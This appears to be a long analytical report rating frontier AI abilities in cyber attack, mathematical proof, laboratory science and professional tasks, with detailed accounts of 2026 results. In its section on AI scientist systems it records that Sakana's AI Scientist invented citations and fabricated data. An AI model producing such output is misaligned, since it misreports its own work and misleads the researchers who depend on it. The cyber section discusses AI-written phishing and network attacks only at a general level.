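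One explanation is that many attackers don't need new software flaws. CSIS reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and that weaknesses in passwords and other identity controls mattered in almost 90% of the cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password gains little from an AI that finds flaws, but might gain more from one that writes convincing emails. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing messages as on traditional ones.

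CSIS also cites an 89% increase between 2024 and 2025 in attacks by groups that use AI. This is poor evidence that AI caused more attacks, because the number would also rise if existing groups adopted AI without attacking more often.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Fast updates close known flaws but can't stop an attacker who finds new ones. CSIS therefore recommends layered defences, such as dividing a network into sections and giving each account as little access as possible, so that one flaw does not expose the whole network. These measures make an attack take longer, which gives defenders more chances to detect it.

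### Ratings

Frontier AI systems are rated "level with professionals" at attacking small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has a foothold. The rating relies on AISI's estimate of how long experts would take, since no published test has timed professionals on the same range. In RAND's challenges, agents quickly solved attack chains that had defeated people with technical backgrounds. This gives the rating some direct support, but those people were not professional attackers.

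The rating for well-defended networks is "not fairly measured". GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy suggests that technical protections alone probably wouldn't stop such a model once it was inside, but it is unknown whether the model could beat a competent security team. A fair test would have models and elite human teams attack the same guarded network from outside, and would count an attempt as a failure if the defenders removed the attacker before it reached its goal.

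## Mathematical research

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of AI systems outdoing the best individuals, though only in part of what mathematicians do. Skilled people have already tried and failed to solve its open problems, which provides a human comparison that AISI's cyber ranges lacked. A computer can also check every step of a proposed proof.

A contest problem has a short solution that its author already knows and that contestants have a few hours to find, whereas an open problem has no known solution, and nobody can say in advance how long one would be or whether existing ideas are enough. Mathematicians also decide which problems deserve years of work, and they build theories, which are sets of definitions and results that make families of problems easier. For example, Leslie Valiant defined two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, in 1979, and nobody could prove that they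 differ until 47 years later.

### From contests to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year for secondary-school students, worth 42 points in all. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, one point short of a gold medal. The conditions favoured the systems, because people first translated the problems into formal language and the systems spent up to three days on a problem, whereas students have nine hours for all six. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, just enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the students' time limits. About one student in nine also won gold, and a few had perfect scores, seven points above the models.

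FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in November 2024, is closer to research. Its problems are original and can take specialists days, but the people who wrote them know the answers. At first, models solved under 2% of them. Epoch AI later added a set of open problems, for which a correct answer is a new mathematical result. It chose problems for which a program can check a proposed answer.

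The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some famous and many that few people had seriously attempted. A timeline on the website of Lean, a program for checking proofs, records that an AI-written formal proof settled problem 707 in October 2025. Two mathematicians had found the answer themselves and used a model to write the formal version. They then learned that someone had published a different answer in 1947, before Erdős posed the problem. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 found an argument for problem 728, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a machine-checked proof. People chose the problem and gave feedback on a first attempt.

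In May, an OpenAI language model solved a better-known problem, the unit distance problem, which is the question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Six months later, AI systems were solving the most famous problems in mathematics.

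### How the search works

People or AI systems can write a proof as code in Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. This removes much of the repeated checking by hand that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. Systems that search for proofs decide which attempts to keep by using such checks or a second model that looks for gaps in the argument.

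OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows the method at full scale. The famous question is whether a smooth flow can break down into something infinitely violent. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises OpenAI's account, which amounts to this sequence:

1. Groups of agents explored different variants of the problem.
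2. A group obtained an intermediate result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and this result went back into the search.
3. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collected useful insights and passed them between groups.
4. After 88 hours, the successful group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had a proposed solution.
5. The system spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. When Lean rejects a step, an agent can repair that step and try again.

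The successful group's search comes to about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent.

Reliable checking makes it useful to attempt a proof thousands of times. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and a model makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof will pick out the five or so correct ones. A reader who accepts 1% of wrong proofs will also let about 50 of those through, so only about one accepted proof in eleven will be correct. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have been retracted.

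The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster questioned whether the pair's private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

### The results of autumn 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Writing in *Shtetl-Optimized*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) counted 372, while Williams gives 706. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one is computationally infeasible. The two most famous results of the next seven weeks came from Anthropic.

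| Result | AI system | What people did | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO silver, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Translated the problems | Formal checking, then human graders |
| IMO gold, 2025 | Gemini; an OpenAI model | Set the problems | Human graders |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Disputed | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude | Alpöge chose the setting and two ideas to combine | Lean and several independent checkers |
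| VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | Internal Claude model; an OpenAI model separately | Anthropic staff improved the presentation of Claude's paper | Lean |
| Fast minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Three researchers verified and simplified the proof | Human reading |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most slightly more than a million. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis and a more general version, and released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code.

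Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right place to try them on the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. One key construction was a chain of transformations, and Claude proposed making its length the square root of the range of numbers under study, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The final stretch took six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the general proof on November 16. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found the same starting point alone.

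The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day. The volunteers confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Without a comparison of the statements, Lean could verify a theorem different from the intended one, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, and AI models had become good at finding such bugs, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner's own checker, which the volunteers used, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Another checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according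 to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different. Both proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. Valiant conjectured that no small set of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table.

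"Small" here means at most nᵏ operations for an n-by-n table and some fixed k. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's lower bound, which for some constant c > 0 is

2^(c(log₂ n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log₂ n)^(1/3))

The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so it eventually passes any fixed k. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound, so the exact number needed is still unknown. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean.

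These were internal models, but a publicly available model also produced a major result that week. The result concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, researchers had wanted a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without relying on random choices. Three researchers published such a method, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

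### Were the results new?

In September 2026, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", argued that AI results in mathematics had been presented as more novel than they were. This can happen when a problem listed as open already has an answer in an old journal, as with Problem 707. Buckmaster's complaint raises another possibility, that a model's result draws partly on work that people have not yet published.

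Neither explanation works well for the later proofs. Generations of mathematicians had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to believe that a published one was overlooked. One mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a draft of more than 900 pages that used no AI, but his approach is different and, by his own account, far from ready. Specialists had spent years on geometric complexity theory, a programme aimed at the VP versus VNP question, but Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, judged the advance to go far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

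The proofs do build on earlier work. Alpöge describes the Riemann argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, and Fortnow traces the VP argument partly to diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and a new combination that settles a 167-year-old problem counts as new by the standards they apply to one another. The criticism is therefore fair for some results before September but not for the largest ones since.

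### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The most famous problem left is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP) is also quick to solve (the class P). Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Most experts believe P and NP differ, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3 that the question was still open.

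In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every possible efficient method, including every neural network, and he sees no good approach. The VP result helps less than its name suggests, because a program restricted to addition and multiplication may be far weaker than an ordinary one. A reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that centuries of work have solved other problems that once looked hopeless.

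Aaronson (2026), by contrast, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had come to feel "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The immediate cause was a result on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and many researchers had expected ω to be 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

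The results of 2026 are stronger evidence against Fortnow's confidence than for any particular date. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another problem of that rank would be solved by the end of the year. Mathematicians had evidently misjudged how far away a solution was. However, the solved problems are not a representative sample, and announcements of successes don't show how many attempts failed. P versus NP could be among the problems that current methods can't solve.

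### From mathematics to research in general

If AI can outdo the best mathematicians, it may soon outdo the best researchers in every field. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems have solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians.
2. They did it by generating many attempts, checking them and building on what worked, and nothing in that method is specific to mathematics.
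3. Other fields can check results well and quickly enough for the method to work there.
4. AI can also learn to choose good questions, or people can keep choosing them without slowing the work down.

The autumn's proofs show that AI can solve such problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argues that the method should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Hacking fits that description because a program can confirm that an exploit works.

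The premise about checking is the weakest. A computer verified the Riemann proof in minutes, but a medical treatment may need years of trials, and the results may still be uncertain. In the earlier example, a reader who accepted only 1% of bad proofs still ended up with mostly bad ones, and many scientific tests are less reliable than that. OpenAI's agents also did not have to wait for experiments. If each attempt had needed a week in a laboratory, running 10,000 agents would have required 10,000 laboratory places, and the search would have taken months.

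Goals are also unusually fixed in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, and a proposed proof of it is either valid or not. In research on ageing, by contrast, a large part of the work is still turning "understand ageing" into a question whose answer can be checked.

AI development lies somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers and many produce a score. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

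Williams objects that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The researcher Ege Erdil was also more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month, giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's analogy is most plausible for the parts of AI research where results can be scored easily and reliably. It gives much less reason to expect the same surge in fields where progress has to wait for physical processes, and a date of 2030 for every field depends on those fields too.

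### More proofs than anyone can read

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof but dismissed it as slop after it ran past 250,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without AI help. Claude produced a better-written version when Fortnow asked for one.

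The same problem has reached ordinary academic work. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. A group of theory faculty has also urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them, according to Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?*

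Both proposals treat a finished proof as weaker evidence of a person's skill than it used to be. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining it, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Explaining results could become the main limit on how fast people benefit from new ones, though an AI system that can use a theorem no one understands would not have to wait for an explanation.

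### Rating

Frontier AI systems are "above the best individuals" at proving precisely stated conjectures. The rating applies to developers' strongest systems with very large computing budgets, in at least one case with an expert choosing the direction. Unequal conditions can't explain the result, because people had had decades to solve the same problems. The rating does not mean that AI can solve any given problem.

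AI's ability to choose problems and build theories is "not fairly measured". Riemann and Valiant posed the questions that AI answered in November. It will take longer to judge whether AI can pose questions that good, because mathematicians usually learn how good a question was from the work it later leads to.

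## Experimental science

A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes. A biologist who suspects that a drug kills leukaemia cells has to grow the cells, add the drug and wait. Research that depends on evidence from the physical world has six stages:

1. Reading: finding out what other people have established.
2. Hypothesis: proposing an explanation, or a candidate such as a drug, that a test could prove wrong.
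3. Design: choosing the test, the comparison and the quantities.
4. Physical execution: handling the materials and taking the measurements.
5. Analysis: turning raw measurements into results.
6. Interpretation: deciding what the results mean, whether they are new and what to test next.

A stage of a project is autonomous if nobody chooses between options, corrects the work or supplies a missing step while it runs. People may still start the software or approve a network connection. A system's autonomy is then the list of stages it can run this way, and even one stage left to people can take most of a project's time and money.

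Machines ran whole experiments long before language models could. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot from the 2000s that proposed its own hypotheses about yeast genetics, tested them and interpreted the results. Adam was built for one narrow subject, whereas language models can work on many but rarely run every stage of the research.

### AI scientist systems

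| System | What ran without people | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist (Google, 2025) | Reading, hypothesis | Chose which hypotheses to test and ran the tests |
| Robin (FutureHouse, 2025) | Reading, hypothesis, analysis | Ran the experiments |
| Kosmos (Edison Scientific, 2025) | Reading, hypothesis, analysis, interpretation | Supplied the goal and the data |
| AI Scientist (Sakana AI, 2024–25) | Every stage, but only for experiments on computers | Set the topic and chose papers to submit |
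| GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio (OpenAI, 2025) | Hypothesis, design | Ran the experiments |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks (OpenAI, 2026) | Design, analysis, much of the execution | Set the goal, prepared materials and looked after the equipment |
| Claude protein design (Anthropic, 2026) | Design | Chose the targets, then made and tested the proteins |
| Claude enzyme search (Anthropic, 2026) | Search and first analysis of existing data | Chose the enzyme family, directed later analysis and ran laboratory tests |

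Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In one test, it looked for existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and collaborating laboratories confirmed some of its proposals in cell lines. However, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided this work and decided which experiments to run first. So the result can't show how good the system's unselected ideas were, or whether the same experts would have found equally good candidates without it. To find out, a laboratory would have to test a mix of human and AI proposals without knowing which were which.

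*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) describes how Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also uses analysed laboratory results to revise its hypotheses and propose follow-up experiments. Robin suggested that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Follow-up laboratory tests supported the idea.

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. Given a goal and a dataset, it spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analysing the data. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. At the overall rate, a report with 20 statements would contain about four errors. Errors would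 be most likely in the interpretations, where they do the most harm. These 2025 results have no human baseline, so they don't show whether a scientist working to the same deadline would have been more accurate.

Sakana AI's AI Scientist can take an idea through to a finished paper, but its experiments are machine-learning programs, so it does no physical laboratory work. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports that the second version wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Sakana had submitted three papers, and workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. The developers documented failures such as invented citations and fabricated data.

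OpenAI's laboratory projects tried to improve results that a quick test could measure. In a project with Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of cloning DNA, scientists tested them and reported the results back, and the method became 79 times as efficient. In another with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Such projects suit AI because each attempt gets a clear score, as it does with proofs and exploits. They are weaker evidence about research in which nobody yet knows what to measure.

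*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026) found no verified case in which an agent had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without people. Adam arguably did this in a narrow area of yeast genetics, so the finding is best read as applying to general agents. The systems that reasoned most independently still needed people to do laboratory work, while those that completed the whole research cycle on their own ran experiments only on computers.

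Some newer developers want to keep people involved. *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) describes a system that alternates between investigating alone and letting a scientist choose which hypotheses to pursue. The steered version beat autonomous agents on a protein-prediction benchmark, but the systems ran differently and had different research budgets, so the advantage may not have come from the scientist.

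### Design and analysis

The clearest comparison with skilled people is in designing small proteins that bind tightly to a target protein, which is how many medicines work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a project to design such proteins for 15 targets. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 chose where on each target to bind, ran specialist design programs and selected the candidates. They received a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens at the start and no scientific guidance after that. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins.

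Claude models produced 1,320 binder designs, of which 354 bound to their targets, and all but one target had at least one successful design. Hit rates ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and set-up, whereas 10% to 15% is typical of the field. The typical rate comes from other campaigns, often against other targets, so the gap is only a rough measure of skill. A public competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1 gives a closer comparison. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants. Its top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winner among 245 entries, which is stronger evidence than the difference in hit rates because an open competition may attract many weak entries. However, Claude had up to 2,500 hours on a high-end AI chip for each target, and the entrants may have had much less computing power.

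A protein that binds to its target is only a first step toward a drug, which must also be safe and reach the right part of the body. The ability to design such proteins could also help someone design a biological weapon, and Anthropic has not made it available to general users of Claude Fable 5.

AI systems can also write ordinary laboratory instructions. According to the newsletter summary *A Research Agent for All Biology*, experts scored cloning protocols from the agent Biomni at about 4.5 out of 5 across ten tests. Protocols by human experts scored about the same, and those by trainees scored lower.

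Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of one compound to analyze. Claude finished in under 25 minutes and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing per spectrum for one of the two types of spectra. Most of the time saved was therefore probably waiting time. Claude initially misread a follow-up measurement, reporting that four signals had disappeared when only two had, but caught the mistake itself.

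Agents sometimes fail at much simpler steps. In a post for Anthropic, Luebbert describes asking agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers gave the agents a conventional program for the retrieval. An error in retrieval can lead to a false conclusion even if every later step is sound.

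### The disputed enzyme

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching databases of genetic sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use as tools. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

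One report described a reverse transcriptase in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude flagged a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats around its gene, each repeat about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

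The agents ran the search without human intervention, but in the next phase, according to the technical report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats appear as separate short RNA molecules when one of these viruses infects a bacterium, which suggests that the repeats have some use. As of October, nobody knew what that use was or had shown that the enzyme was active, let alone that it could edit genes.

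Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic implied. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

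If Mestre is right about the dates, Copenhagen saw the pattern first, although Anthropic was the first to announce it. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, partly because outsiders can't check what somebody knew privately. Anthropic has a good claim by that custom, although the bioengineer Seth Shipman told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

A separate question is whether Claude found the pattern independently. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA, and traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence that Claude could see the repeats, but weaker evidence about why it considered them worth reporting. A cleaner test would repeat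 the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team first shared its work. If Claude did find the pattern independently, Mestre's earlier work would strengthen the case for Claude's ability, because the agents would have picked out something that specialists had thought worth years of study.

Dividing the credit between Claude and Anthropic's scientists is harder. The scientists chose the enzyme family and wrote the prompt, and the biologist Ilya Finkelstein noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Measuring the scientists' share would require giving the same model to people without their training and comparing the results.

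Some biologists doubt that there has been a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. CRISPR's history supports this view, since researchers first reported its repeats in 1987 and took about 20 years to show that they were part of a defence against viruses. By that standard, neither Anthropic nor Copenhagen has yet published a discovery. But the search shows that agents can go through far more data than a person could read and notice something they had not been told to look for.

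### More ideas than tests

A September 2026 survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain suggests that AI has sped up some stages of research much more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that the scientists saved nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years.

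Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this, someone who spends a quarter of them checking gains a little over five hours.

These are respondents' own estimates, and the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so other causes, such as tighter laboratory budgets, could explain some of the backlog. A longer list of hypotheses is not necessarily a better one, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the hypotheses' quality. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

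Usage records are consistent with the survey. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it AI speeds up. If a share f of the time becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

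S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If desk work takes 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant desk work would raise this only to 1.7, because the remaining 60% would take as long as before.

AI can also help a slow laboratory by sending it better candidates, which the formula leaves out. If the share of designs that work rises from 12.5% to 35%, the same number of tests produces almost three times as many successes. Discovery can therefore speed up even as the backlog grows, provided that scientists can tell which ideas to test first.

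### Simulation, robots and waiting

Optimists expect AI to remove the laboratory bottleneck too. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Accurate simulations would replace many experiments, and automated laboratories would run the rest day and night. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more cautiously that each field speeds up to the extent that it can remove its own validation bottlenecks.

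Simulation has already replaced some laboratory work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, predicts shapes that once took months to determine. But it was trained on many thousands of structures that people had measured, and few biological questions have comparable data. A simulation also can't reveal an effect that its model leaves out, such as an unknown side effect of a drug.

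Automated laboratories produce new evidence, but only from a narrow range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories of AI agents, told Hall that automation covers "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Even a perfect robot could confirm only what its test measures. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that claims about novelty and mechanism still need separate checks, as the ART dispute illustrates.

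Time is the hardest limit to overcome. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however many robots a company owns. Researchers can run more trials at once or measure an early sign, such as tumour size, instead of survival. But early signs sometimes fail to predict survival, and experiments that depend on earlier results still have to be run in order.

Amodei's estimate implies a tenfold speed-up. When each experiment depends on the one before, the formula allows that only if the part that AI can't speed up takes less than a tenth of the original time. Drug development is far from meeting this condition, because trials in people alone take years. A field could still produce ten times as many results by running more projects at once, if it had enough laboratories, materials and volunteers. So the optimists are probably right about work made up of short,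 cheap and standard tests, such as improving an enzyme, but much too optimistic about medicine and ageing. In those fields, the advantage would go to organisations that already have laboratories and access to patients.

### Ratings

The ratings for design and analysis apply only to the tasks named in the table. The analysis rating is the easiest to overturn because it depends on a single compound.

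| Stage | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Not fairly measured | Kosmos's accuracy figures have no human baseline |
| Hypothesis | Not fairly measured | Experts chose which proposals to test |
| Design: small binding proteins | Level with the best individuals | Claude's top RBX1 design beat a competition winner |
| Design: cloning protocols | Level with professionals | Experts scored Biomni's protocols as highly as human experts' |
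| Physical execution | Below professionals | Automated laboratories can run few kinds of experiment |
| Analysis: routine chemical measurements | Level with professionals | Claude's results matched a contract laboratory's |
| Interpretation | Not fairly measured | Kosmos was least accurate here, but nobody tested scientists on the same task |

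## Professional work: graded tasks and field studies

Most office work produces a deliverable, which is something a client or manager can inspect, such as a contract, a floor plan or a spreadsheet. No program can check a deliverable the way Lean checks a proof, so the best tests use paid judges from the same profession.

The economic usefulness of AI can be measured by the quality of a single deliverable, by the share of whole projects that a system completes well enough for a client to accept, or by the change in what a worker or firm produces once AI is available. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might write better tax memos than most accountants and fail at nearly every full audit, yet still let an accounting firm serve 10% more clients.

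### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure the quality of single deliverables. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid or very common occupations that people do mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The occupations, listed in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), range from lawyers and nurse practitioners to private detectives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

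The headline scores come from 220 of these tasks. The graders, who were other professionals in the same occupation, read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task.

OpenAI usually reports how often the model's work won or tied. Because a tie counts for both sides, two equally good experts would each score 50% plus half the share of ties, or 57% when 14% of comparisons are tied. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so it was still behind the experts. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the time and tied 14%, which put it clearly ahead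 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later gave win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these models date from April 2026 or earlier.

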